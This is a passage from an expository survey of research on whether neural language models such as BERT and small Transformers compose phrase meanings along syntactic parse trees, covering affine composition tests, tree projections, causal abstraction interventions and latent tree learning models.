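Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested the equation directly on 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts with hand-checked parse trees. They split each phrase in two according to its tree and predicted its vector from the vectors of the halves. The method that worked best overall was an affine map, which multiplies each half by a weight and adds a constant:

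r(x) ≈ α₁ r(a) + α₂ r(b) + β

For BERT, the weights were 12 for the left half and 20 for the right, so the vector for "green eggs and ham" is roughly 12 times the one for "green eggs" plus 20 times the one for "and ham", plus the constant. Only the direction of the result counts, because the researchers score predictions by cosine. Most linguists wouldn't recognise "and ham" as a phrase. It appears because Liu and Neubig converted every tree so that each node has exactly two branches.

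The predictions have cosines above 0.9 for every model, but even a bad prediction gets a high cosine because each model's vectors all point in similar directions. For RoBERTa's start token, using the vector of the left half as the prediction gives 0.9985. Liu and Neubig therefore also divided each prediction's distance from the correct vector by its distance from the vector of a random phrase. This ratio is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1 for a useless one.

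| Model and vector | Cosine, affine map | Error ratio, affine map | Error ratio, copying the right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, start token | 0.932 | 0.391 | 0.390 |
| RoBERTa, start token | 0.9995 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| DeBERTa, start token | 0.9997 | 0.937 | 0.709 |
| BERT, average of tokens | 0.907 | 0.210 | 0.217 |
| RoBERTa, average of tokens | 0.990 | 0.210 | 0.243 |
| DeBERTa, average of tokens | 0.963 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
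| GPT-2, average of tokens | 0.998 | 0.348 | 0.423 |

The last column shows the results of using the right half's vector as the prediction and ignoring the left half. This does about as well as the affine map in most rows, and better for DeBERTa's start token (DeBERTa is another variant of BERT). So most of the success doesn't require composing the two halves. The right half's vector probably predicts well because the right half usually contains most of the words. The most common type of phrase in the data is a preposition and a noun phrase, like "in" and "American romance", and many others have a short word like "the" or "to" on the left.

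When a phrase is represented by the average of its word vectors, part of the fit also follows from the arithmetic of averaging. If the vectors of individual words didn't depend on context, the average for a four-word phrase would be exactly a quarter of the vector for its first word plus three quarters of the average for the other three. The affine map would then predict phrases well even if the network did nothing to combine the words' meanings.

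### What idioms add

Idioms provide a check on this test. The meaning of "gravy train" doesn't follow from the meanings of "gravy" and "train", so a function that composes ordinary phrases should predict the idiom's vector badly, provided that vector represents what the idiom means. An idiom can have the same parse tree as a literal phrase, so a difference in how well the function predicts them can't be due to the tree. If the function predicts idioms as well as literal phrases, either the network hasn't represented the idioms' meanings or the function is capturing something other than composition.

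Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with literal phrases of the same grammatical structure and similar frequency, such as "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). If the affine map captures composition of meaning, it should predict phrases with higher ratings more accurately.

The strongest correlation was only 0.19, for RoBERTa's start token, and several models showed none. People rated "gravy train" and "shrinking violet" among the least compositional phrases, but for RoBERTa's averages, one of the least predictable was "advertisement revenue". The researchers also checked whether an idiom's vector was harder to predict than its match's, using pairs in which people had rated the idiom as less compositional. It was harder in 60% of pairs in the best case and in 46% with BERT's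 start token, while guessing would give 50%.

This result shows that predictability, measured this way, is a poor guide to whether a phrase's meaning comes from its parts. Names were a partial exception. They were harder to predict than other phrases for all but one kind of vector, as we would expect if a name doesn't describe its bearer. The result doesn't show that the models misunderstand idioms, because the researchers told their raters to consider the idiomatic meaning of a phrase if it also had a literal one, but the models received the phrases alone, with no context to favour either meaning.

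An older kind of vector did somewhat better. Andreas trained vectors for words and for noun compounds on newspaper text, and measured how well the sum of two word vectors matched the compound. The error had a correlation of −0.34 with people's ratings of how compositional the compounds are. "Polo shirt" and "research project" were among the easiest to predict, and "lip service" and "nest egg" among the hardest. (The two correlations come from different phrases and rating scales, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

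### Predictable from its parts, or computed from them?

In Andreas's experiment with compounds, the training method treated each compound as a single word and learned its vector from the words that tend to appear near it. It did not compute the vector for "polo shirt" from the vectors for "polo" and "shirt". The vector is still predictable from the parts, because people write about polo shirts in much the same contexts as about polo and shirts.

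A Transformer computes a phrase's vector from the input words, but not necessarily from the vectors that the researchers use for the phrase's parts. Liu and Neubig's method takes vectors for "green eggs", "and ham" and the whole phrase from three separate runs of the model. The third run, on the whole phrase, doesn't compute the vectors from the first two. The equation describes how the results of the three runs are related, and needn't match any step within a single run.

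Imagine a machine that adds the numbers 3, 4 and 5 all at once and returns 12. We can predict 12 equally well from 3 and the result for "4, 5", which is 9, or from 5 and the result for "3, 4", which is 7. But the machine never computed 9 or 7 on the way to 12. A network that mixed all the words of a sentence in a single step could likewise pass the prediction test under several different trees.

The test can also fail when a network does compose, if the operation is too complicated for an affine map to approximate. A good prediction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to conclude that the network follows the tree, though it would be much stronger evidence if it worked only with the correct tree.

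### Would a different tree do as well?

*Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Pandey, 2023) applied the idea to whole sentences. Pandey built a second network to imitate a model's sentence embedding, the single vector the model produces for a sentence. The second network has a separate module for each grammar rule. For "The actor thanked the chef", one module combines "the" and "chef", another combines the result with "thanked", and a third joins the subject to the verb phrase. Pandey trained the modules together to make the vector at the top of the tree as close as possible to the original embedding.

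Pandey tried this with BERT and four sentence-embedding models, using 1,494 short sentences and 273 rules. The error was scaled so that 1 equals the average squared distance between embeddings. With one linear layer per module, the error on new sentences ranged from 0.536 for the largest model to 0.765 for BERT. Adding a second layer lowered these figures to 0.498 and 0.625. Pandey interprets the numbers as the share of variation the modules fail to explain, and concludes that much composition along syntactic lines is linear.

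That interpretation seems too generous. Guessing the average embedding every time, without looking at the sentence, scores about 0.5 on any set of embeddings. For example, suppose half of all sentences have the embedding 0 and the other half have 2. The squared distance between two random sentences is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2. Always guessing 1 gives a squared error of 1, which is half that average, so the score is 0.5. If Pandey averaged over pairs of sentences, as the description suggests, even the best modules did no better than guessing the average, and BERT's did worse. The problem may be the small amount of data, since each module has about a million parameters and there were only 1,250 training sentences.

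Even if the errors were much lower, we would still need to know whether the correct parse was the reason. Neither Pandey nor Liu and Neubig report results for wrong or random trees. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) uses a similar control for image models. It divides the tree reconstruction error for an image's real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones, because some vectors are easier to decompose than others, whatever the parts. For sentences, researchers could train the same modules on trees that group "actor thanked the" together and see how much the error rises. They would need to include trees that no grammar allows, since Steedman's grammar also permits "the actor thanked" as a unit.

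In a small test with a control, Pandey trained a module to combine determiners with nouns, as in "the chef". The module had larger errors on quantifiers like "several" and still larger errors on adjectives. This fits the idea that quantifiers are intermediate between determiners and adjectives, and it suggests that the module learned something about how determiners combine. But Pandey trained the module separately, so the test doesn't show that the sentence embeddings depend on such a step.

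### Merging phrases inside a running model

To learn whether a model computes with phrases, researchers have to intervene while it runs. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) used a method called Constituent-Aware Pooling, which merges the hidden states of all the tokens in a constituent into one vector at a chosen layer. For example, the vectors for "thanked", "the" and "chef" could become one, and the remaining layers would work with a shorter sequence. If the model already treats the phrase as a unit at that layer, they reason, merging should do little harm.

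They merged states by adding them, averaging them, taking the largest value in each position of the vectors, or keeping only the last token's state. They did this for phrases, which they found with an automatic parser, and for the pieces into which models split long or rare words. The eight models came from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to name something from its definition, give a synonym, and give a more general term, such as "polygon" for "hexagon".

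Aljaafari and colleagues tested only items that the model had originally answered correctly. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on definitions.

| Where they merged the states | Word pieces, averaged | Phrases, averaged | Phrases, last token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 12.3 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
| A quarter of the way | 8.6 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
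| Three quarters of the way | 4.0 | 74.7 | 39.9 |
| Last layer | 0.4 | 62.2 | 2.4 |

Merging did the most damage in early layers. It often damaged larger models more, but on this task it did more damage to the smaller of the two Llama models. For Gemma and Llama, merging phrases made the output so bad that the researchers left out the detailed results. They conclude that composition is spread across the depth of the model rather than happening at any particular layer. They suggest that training to predict the next token makes models more likely to keep information about individual tokens separate and combine it late.

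The much smaller drops for word pieces don't show that the model composes words but not phrases. Merging word pieces shortened Qwen's definitions by only about 3% on average, so many definitions must have hardly changed.

A more serious objection is that merging creates states that never occurred in training. A model could compose "thanked the chef", store the result at "chef", and use the states at "thanked" and "the" for other purposes. Averaging the three states would mix this result with unrelated information, and later layers might not be able to use it. Accuracy would then fall even though the model had composed the phrase.

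The results from the last layer support this objection. Almost no computation remains at that point, so merging can hardly interrupt any composition, yet averaging phrases still lowered the score by 62 points. The prompts end with "is called a", and the model predicts the answer from the state of the last token. Averaging that state with its neighbours probably harms the prediction directly. When the researchers kept the last token's state intact, the score dropped by only 2.4 points.

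Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls to address the objection. They rescaled the merged vectors to their original length, copied each merged vector back to all the positions it came from, and merged tokens in random groups. They ran these only for word pieces, on the definition task, with three models that they had trained further on it. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after merging a quarter of the way through:

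| Merging | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the same word | 67.4 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Same, rescaled | 58.5 | 67.1 | 95.0 |
| Same, copied to all positions | 21.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Random groups | 23.8 | 39.0 | 37.0 |

Rescaling made little difference in most cases, so the length of the merged vectors isn't the main problem. Merging random groups did much more harm than merging word pieces. The researchers take this as confirmation that the damage reflects linguistic structure rather than unfamiliar input.

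The copying control suggests otherwise. It uses the same merged vectors as ordinary merging, so it shouldn't lose more information, but it did far more damage. The obvious explanation is that the input was unfamiliar to the model. The comparison with random groups may also be unfair, because those groups may have changed more tokens. The researchers don't report how large the groups were. Merging word pieces shortened GPT-2's definitions by only 3% on average, so random groups of the same size would have left many prompts almost unchanged. A fall to 37% suggests that the random groups changed many more tokens. The same may be true of copying, which would weaken that comparison too.

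None of these controls involves the parse tree, since the pieces of a word aren't phrases. Testing the tree's role would require merging "thanked the chef" in some runs and an equally long stretch that isn't a constituent, such as "actor thanked the", in others. If both merges caused equal drops, the drops for phrases wouldn't show whether the model follows the tree.

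## Is the computation as a whole shaped like a tree?

A network could build one phrase from its parts and handle the rest of the sentence in some other way. It could also follow a tree that no linguist has proposed, which a test based on annotated parse trees would miss. Researchers have tried two ways around these problems. One is to search all possible trees for the one that best fits the network. The other is to write down a tree-shaped algorithm and check whether the network has a counterpart for each step, by moving parts of the network's state from one input to another.

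### Searching for the best-fitting tree

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, start from a simple property of bottom-up composition. If a network builds a vector for "thanked the chef" from those words alone, the vector should be the same whether an actor or a waiter did the thanking. Their method uses this to find a tree:

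1. Run the network on the whole sentence and add up the final vectors of the words in some stretch p. Call the sum v.
2. Run it again, but from a chosen layer onward, stop the words in p from receiving information from the rest of the sentence. Call the new sum ṽ.
3. Measure the distance between v and ṽ as 1 minus their cosine similarity. A small distance means that context matters little for p. Do this for every stretch of the sentence.
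4. Look for the tree whose stretches have the smallest total distance, considering only trees in which each phrase splits into two parts.

The result is the network's tree projection. For example, "Actors thanked chefs" has two possible trees, [actors [thanked chefs]] and [[actors thanked] chefs]. Both contain the three single words and the whole sentence, so they differ only in their two-word phrase. Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "thanked chefs" and 0.3 for "actors thanked", and the other distances add up to 0.6. The first tree then totals 0.7 and the second 0.9, so the method picks the first, which is also the usual parse.

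To measure how tree-like the network is, Murty and colleagues compare the best tree with random ones:

tree score = average over sentences of (mean total for random trees − total for the best tree)

In the example, the two trees average 0.8, so the score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The comparison is necessary because a network that ignores context and gives each word a fixed vector has a distance of 0 for every stretch. Every tree then fits perfectly, so none fits better than average and the score is 0.

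In practice the search is greedy. It picks the best way to split the sentence in two, then the best way to split each part, and so on. This is fast but can miss the best tree.

A tree-shaped network computes each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. Murty and colleagues also prove that the best such network imitates the Transformer with an error no larger than the total distance of the best trees. The proof uses a hypothetical tree-shaped network that outputs exactly ṽ for every phrase. Its error equals the total distance, and the best tree-shaped network's error can't be larger.

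But the proof lets this imaginary network be as large as necessary, so it could store a separate vector for every phrase in the data, much like Zadrozny's lookup tables. A small distance shows that a phrase's vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words, but not that a simple operation builds the vector from the phrase's parts. For example, an idiom that means the same thing in every sentence could pass this test perfectly, even though its meaning can't be built from the meanings of its words.

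### Small Transformers become more tree-like

Murty and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on three tasks and applied the method to the encoder, the part that reads the input:

- **COGS:** turn computer-generated English sentences, such as "A cookie was blessed", into logical formulas.
- **M-PCFGSET:** carry out nested commands on lists of symbols, such as reversing or repeating them.
- **GeoQuery:** turn questions like "Which state has the lowest population density?" into logical formulas.

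The researchers studied encoders with two, four and six layers for each of COGS, M-PCFGSET and GeoQuery, but left out the six-layer GeoQuery encoder because it overfitted. Seven of the remaining eight became more tree-like during training. The trees also moved closer to the correct parses on COGS and M-PCFGSET, but not on GeoQuery.

The researchers chose the layer at which to cut off outside information by checking which layer gave trees closest to the correct parses. This could raise the match with those parses, though it doesn't obviously explain why the match kept improving during training.

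They also trained a probe to write out the correct parse from the encoder's vectors. For the four-layer encoders, the probe's scores levelled off after about 4,000 training steps on COGS and 50,000 on M-PCFGSET, while the projected trees continued to improve. On M-PCFGSET, the projected trees were more accurate than the probe's, although the probe was trained on correct parses. Perhaps the information needed for the parse can be read from the vectors early in training, and the network only later starts to treat phrases as units.

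As a check, the researchers added noise to one word's input vector and measured how far another word's final vector moved. In six of the eight encoders, the final vector moved more when the two words belonged to the same constituent of the projected tree than when they didn't, even for words equally far apart in the sentence. With random trees, there was little difference. The projected trees therefore partly reflect how information flows through the encoder. We should partly expect this, though, because the method looks for phrases that depend little on their surroundings.

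More tree-like encoders also did better at compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar words and structures. Murty and colleagues saved many versions of the four-layer encoder during five training runs per task and tested each version on new combinations. On COGS and GeoQuery, both the tree score and the match with the correct parses correlated with accuracy on these combinations more strongly than accuracy on ordinary test sentences did. On M-PCFGSET, ordinary accuracy already predicted generalisation perfectly, so neither measure could do better. The researchers suggest choosing the most tree-like version of a model when no test of generalisation is available. That may be good advice, but longer training could explain why versions became both more tree-like and better at generalising.

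One objection is that the tasks were already tree-shaped. The COGS sentences come from a grammar that builds sentences as trees, and the commands in M-PCFGSET are nested. GeoQuery's questions are ordinary English, but the formula for each is close to a parse of the question. It isn't very surprising that a network with two to six layers becomes tree-like when it learns such a task. Large models trained on ordinary text might become tree-like only where the text requires it, and much of their computation might be quite different.

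One of Murty and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They trained encoders on the sentences from COGS and GeoQuery to fill in missing words, as BERT does. None of these encoders' trees moved closer to the correct parses, and some of the encoders didn't become more tree-like. Murty and colleagues suggest that the encoders may have had too little text to learn from. Another possibility is that the other encoders became tree-like because they had to produce structured formulas.

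### Swapping a value between two inputs

Tree projections compare vectors, but they don't show whether the network's output depends on the phrases. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that does. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. The method tests this with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's state on one input with the same part of its state on another input.

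Their first example is a network that adds three numbers. It might compute x + y and then add z, or it might add all three at once. Suppose we think some location in the network holds x + y. We run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6). Then we repeat the first run, but replace that location's state with its state from the second run. If the location holds x + y, it now holds 9 instead of 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

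A successful swap is better evidence than predicting one vector from others, because it concerns a step within a single run. It shows that everything the output needs from x and y passes through the location. But the swap would also give 12 if the location held 4 and 5 separately and the network added all three numbers later. To find out whether the location holds only the sum of x and y, researchers would also have to check whether its state is the same for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6.

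### Inference between quantified sentences

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They used a dataset of generated sentences with quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For example, "Every silly professor sells not every book" is neutral with respect to "Every silly professor sells not every chair".

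A tree-shaped algorithm can solve the task. It lines up the two sentences and works out how each pair of matching phrases is related, starting with single words. For example, "angry baker" is more specific than "baker", because every angry baker is a baker. At each higher node, it computes the relation between two larger phrases from the relations between their parts. The relation at the top is the answer.

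Here is an interchange worked by hand. The base input is:

- Premise: Every baker eats bread.
- Hypothesis: Every angry baker eats bread.

The answer is entailment. At the node for the subject's adjective and noun, the premise has the more general phrase. The source input is:

- Premise: Some angry baker eats bread.
- Hypothesis: Some baker eats bread.

The answer is again entailment, but now the premise has the more specific phrase. We copy only this relation into the base input and keep everything else, including "every". The algorithm now compares two sentences with "every", and the premise has the more specific subject. "Every angry baker eats bread", for example, doesn't entail "Every baker eats bread", so the answer becomes neutral.

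Each input gives entailment on its own, so swapping a network location that held only the final answer would still give entailment. The swap can give neutral only if the location holds the relation between the subject phrases without the quantifier.

Geiger and colleagues tested BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right. On a hard test set, BERT reached 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%. An earlier network they had designed around the tree reached 80.2%.

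For each node of the tree, they searched the hidden states above the relevant words and above BERT's special tokens. At each location, they tried all one million swaps among 1,000 examples. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the answer the algorithm predicts. At least one of those swaps had to change the algorithm's answer, or a location the network doesn't use could have passed.

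BERT had a sizeable set of this kind for almost every node, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. For the adjective and noun in the object, the best location was a single hidden state in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise.

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes to predict the relation between the two object phrases. The probes succeeded at almost every location tested, and this held after a control task was used to correct for what a probe can memorise. Swaps succeeded at only a few locations, so at most locations a probe could predict the relation but the swaps provided no evidence that the network used it there.

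There are three reasons not to conclude that BERT runs the whole tree-shaped algorithm. First, Geiger and colleagues trained both networks to give the relation for every pair of matching phrases, not just for the two sentences, so they had taught BERT the value of each node. The LSTM had the same training, though, and did much worse. Second, they tested the nodes one at a time, and successful swaps for the object and the verb phrase don't show that BERT computes the verb phrase's value from the object's. Third, as in the addition example, the hidden state might hold the nouns and adjectives separately rather than the relation between them.

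### A network that partly bypasses the grammar

If a network composes meanings by general rules, it should handle a familiar kind of phrase in a new position. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), Kumon and Yanaka tested this by training small Transformers from scratch. The training sentences had prepositional phrases only in direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences had them in indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or in subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). The two tasks were translating the sentences into Japanese and turning them into logical formulas.

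The whole network might fail even if part of it contains a good solution. The researchers therefore looked for a subnetwork by training a mask that switches off some of the network's weights and leaves the others unchanged. These are the percentages of exactly correct outputs on the new sentences:

| Task | New position of the phrase | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
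| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the subnetworks rely on grammar by erasing grammatical information from every layer, so that no linear probe could recover it. Erasing all information about constituents reduced accuracy on the new sentences to almost zero. Erasing all information about dependency links did the same, except in translation. The erasure did little damage to information unrelated to grammar, since a probe could still translate single words almost as well as before.

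They then erased only the information about which phrases modify an indirect object. In their view, a compositional solution for "gave the girl in the room a hat" should then fail completely. Accuracy fell, but much less than when they erased all information about constituents. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on grammar and partly on a solution they call non-compositional.

They also repeated the analysis at different points in training. For translation, accuracy with grammatical information erased hardly changed after about 200 of the 500 passes through the training data, but accuracy without erasure kept rising. This suggests that the network learned the non-compositional solution early and kept it, while a solution based on grammar developed slowly alongside it.

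"Non-compositional" may be too strong. A general rule for noun phrases would treat "the girl in the room" the same way in every position, so erasing information about indirect objects might leave the rule mostly intact. Part of the solution could also come from the mask, because the researchers trained it on sentences with the new structure, although they chose a method that earlier work had found to learn little by itself.

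Two other results show that grammar does matter. When Kumon and Yanaka erased information about phrases modifying direct objects, the subnetwork for subjects improved considerably, which suggests that it had tied such phrases too closely to the position where it had learned them. When they added relative clauses on indirect objects to the training data, the whole network's accuracy on prepositional phrases in that position rose by about 40 percentage points. Most of the gain disappeared when they erased the relevant grammatical information, so the network seems to have relied more on grammar after training on better examples. They caution that these were small models trained on artificial sentences, and larger ones may behave differently.

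### When any algorithm fits any network

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 method swaps hidden states as they are, so it could miss a value that is mixed with others in the same vector. Distributed alignment search, which Boguraev and colleagues used to study fillers and gaps, addresses this by looking for a direction that carries the value. More generally, one can apply any reversible map φ to the hidden state, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

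Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any such map, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs have the same hidden states at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
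- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A network that adds x, y and z all at once can wrongly appear to compute x + y first. Its hidden state is different for every input, so a powerful enough map can work out the input from that state, add x and y itself, and store the sum as one of the numbers it outputs. If z is 3 and a swap changes the stored sum to 9, the reverse map can choose a hidden state that makes the network output 12, as a network that computes x + y first would.

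Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, it matched Pythia models with random weights in 100% of swaps on new examples. The largest model they tried, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

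In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d), where each letter stands for a list of numbers. The task is tree-shaped because one can solve it by making the two comparisons in brackets and then comparing the results. With linear maps, the third layer matched this algorithm much less well than the earlier layers did, which seemed to show where the network makes the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

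The theorem resembles Janssen's proof that any computable assignment of meanings has a compositional grammar. In Janssen's proof an unrestricted final operation does the interpreting, and in this theorem an unrestricted map carries out the algorithm. Both results depend on setting no advance limits on what the operations or the map may do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also connects the theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any physical system carries out any computation under a suitable translation. Philosophers had hoped to block that argument by requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions. The theorem is stronger than the older argument because the match between system and computation holds even under interventions.

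The theorem doesn't undermine Geiger and colleagues' result for BERT, because they didn't train a map. But it does mean we can't simply use more powerful maps to find what theirs might have missed. There is no agreed limit on how powerful a map should be, as there was none for probes. However, in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler maps were enough once the network had more training, so a match that needs only a simple map is still informative.

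### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the map to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an absurd rule that Pythia 1B doesn't follow, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers could still swap the subject's gender between sentences and make the model favour the verb form the rule calls for.

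A toy version shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, g for gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and n for grammatical number (−1 for singular). The model chooses "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise, and g has no effect on the verb. Both subjects are singular, so "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Now describe the same states by two other numbers:

u = g
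w = n − 2g

"The man" becomes (−1, 1) and "the woman" becomes (1, −3). If we replace the u of "the man" with the u of "the woman", we get (1, 1). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = w + 2u = 3, so the model outputs "are". The apparent link between gender and the verb comes entirely from the new description.

Nobody would believe the result in this case, but such a result is harder to dismiss when the algorithm is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that models might do the same. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that let them change the carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B, which changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the part of the hidden state that the map identified, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model probably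 doesn't use that part to add, though it might have compensated for the loss.

Removing a value is therefore a useful check on the results of swapping it. The researchers also suggest looking at where ordinary sentences lie in the space the map describes. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lie in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. For the gender rule, sentences about women lie outside the region where the model produces plural verbs, and only the intervention moves the model's state there.

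### Requiring the parts and the behaviour to agree

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose general conditions for a good explanation of a network. They call the network's parts and the connections between them its "syntax", and what each part computes its "semantics". This syntax isn't the grammar of a sentence, although one could choose parts that correspond to the nodes of a parse tree.

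They require two ways of explaining a part to give the same result. If D is a part, ⟦D⟧ is what it computes, I_S is the explanation based on its place in the structure, and I_C is the explanation based on its behaviour, then

I_S(D) = I_C(⟦D⟧)

We could label a part of the network "combines the verb with its object" only if it behaved that way, not just because of its location. Besides explaining the final output correctly, the explanation must contain enough detail to reconstruct what each part computes, within some tolerance.

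Many explanations could meet these conditions, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the simplest. They measure the cost of describing a network as

cost = length of the wiring diagram + total length of the descriptions of the parts

They add a second penalty for how hard the parts are to explain in human terms. Breaking a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it lowers the first penalty by more than it raises the second.

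This would penalize lookup tables for their length. Suppose a network has vectors for 100 phrases, made from 10 verbs and 10 objects. A table needs 100 entries, while a compositional description needs 20 word vectors and one rule for combining them. If both describe the network equally well, the compositional description is shorter. If the rule works for only a few phrases, the compositional description needs so many exceptions that the table may be shorter. In the same way, we could compare a description that groups "thanked" with "the chef" to one that groups "the actor" with "thanked", or to one that combines all the words at once.

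Gauderis and colleagues respond to the non-linear alignment problem by proposing that researchers first break the network into simple parts and then work out the algorithm from those parts, rather than choosing an algorithm and searching for a map that fits it. The proposal is purely theoretical so far, with no experiments on language models. How hard an explanation is to understand also depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues avoid measuring this difficulty directly by favouring parts they expect people to understand, such as those with few connections. A network might have such parts without combining meanings along a parse tree, so researchers would still have to compare the tree with other ways of grouping the words.

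## When a network can choose its own trees, does it choose grammatical ones?

Researchers can build a tree-structured network, which has to combine words along a parse tree, instead of searching for a tree in an ordinary network. The tree-structured network applies the same function to the two parts of every phrase until a single vector represents the whole sentence.

In the TreeLSTM, a popular version, the function uses gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In simplified form:

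new vector = g₁ × left part + g₂ × right part + g₃ × new content

The network computes the gates and the new content from both parts, so it can keep most of one part and discard most of the other.

A network that chooses its own trees has to follow them, because it has no other way of combining words. But grammatical trees may not be the most useful ones. At first, having a tree seemed to help. *Tree-structured composition in neural networks without tree-structured architectures* (2015) compared tree-structured networks with an LSTM, which reads words in order, on artificial nested sentences. On sentences one step longer than those in training, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 10 points, while the tree-structured networks' accuracy fell by at most 4.4. With more training data that included longer sentences, the LSTM's drop shrank to 3 points.

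### Learning the tree from the task

A latent tree model has to find its own trees. It learns to parse and to combine words at the same time, and the only feedback it gets is whether its final answer is right. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, rebuilt two leading models of this kind:

- **ST-Gumbel** gives every pair of neighbouring words or phrases a score, merges the best pair, and repeats this until one vector is left.
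- **RL-SPINN** goes through the sentence from left to right, deciding at each step whether to take in the next word or merge the last two items.

These choices are hard to learn by gradient descent, as Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*. Suppose a model scores "thanked chefs" at 0.6 and "actors thanked" at 0.4, so it merges "thanked chefs". Raising the second score to 0.41 changes neither the tree nor the answer, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. ST-Gumbel avoids this by merging one pair but calculating the update as if it had blended all the options. RL-SPINN tries a tree and makes the choices that built it more likely if the answer was right. RL-SPINN's feedback is very noisy because each tree gets only one reward and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with sentence length.

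Williams and colleagues trained both models on natural language inference and compared them with an LSTM, a model that had learned to parse from the output of a conventional parser, and networks that were given ready-made trees. The accuracies in the table are for the best of five runs on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from varied sources. The next two columns give the percentage of phrases that two trees share, and depth is the average number of steps from a word to the top of the tree.

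| Source of the trees | Accuracy | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the parser | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM) | 69.1 | – | – | – |
| Conventional parser | 68.2 | – | – | 5.7 |
| Model trained to parse | 68.1 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 6.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 49.9 | 23.7 | 4.1 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 92.7 | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| Random | 68.0 | 32.6 | 27.0 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | 68.2 | 100 | 21.3 | 3.9 |

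ST-Gumbel had the highest accuracy, but its trees matched the parser's no better than random trees did. They also varied considerably between runs, which they shouldn't have if the model had discovered a better grammar of its own. RL-SPINN was consistent only because it nearly always added one word at a time from the left, much as an LSTM does.

Williams and colleagues found that ST-Gumbel usually merged the first two words of a sentence, whatever they were, and tended to join "not" to the next word. It also formed phrases like "we briefly" and "discussed the". They conclude that the trees match no syntactic or semantic theory they know of. The individual phrases are weaker evidence for this than Williams and colleagues suggest, because Steedman's grammar allows phrases of this kind. But even a flexible grammar doesn't explain why the same model learns different trees each time it is trained.

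Random trees did almost as well as the parser's, perhaps because the choice of tree mattered less once each word's vector contained context. A small network had added this context by reading the sentence in both directions before any merging. Without this network, the parser's trees scored 67.6%, random trees 66.2% and ST-Gumbel 67.5%, so ST-Gumbel no longer had an advantage over the parser's trees on this test. These small differences between best runs are far from conclusive, but they are consistent with a modest benefit from grammar.

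### Trees with no grammar in them

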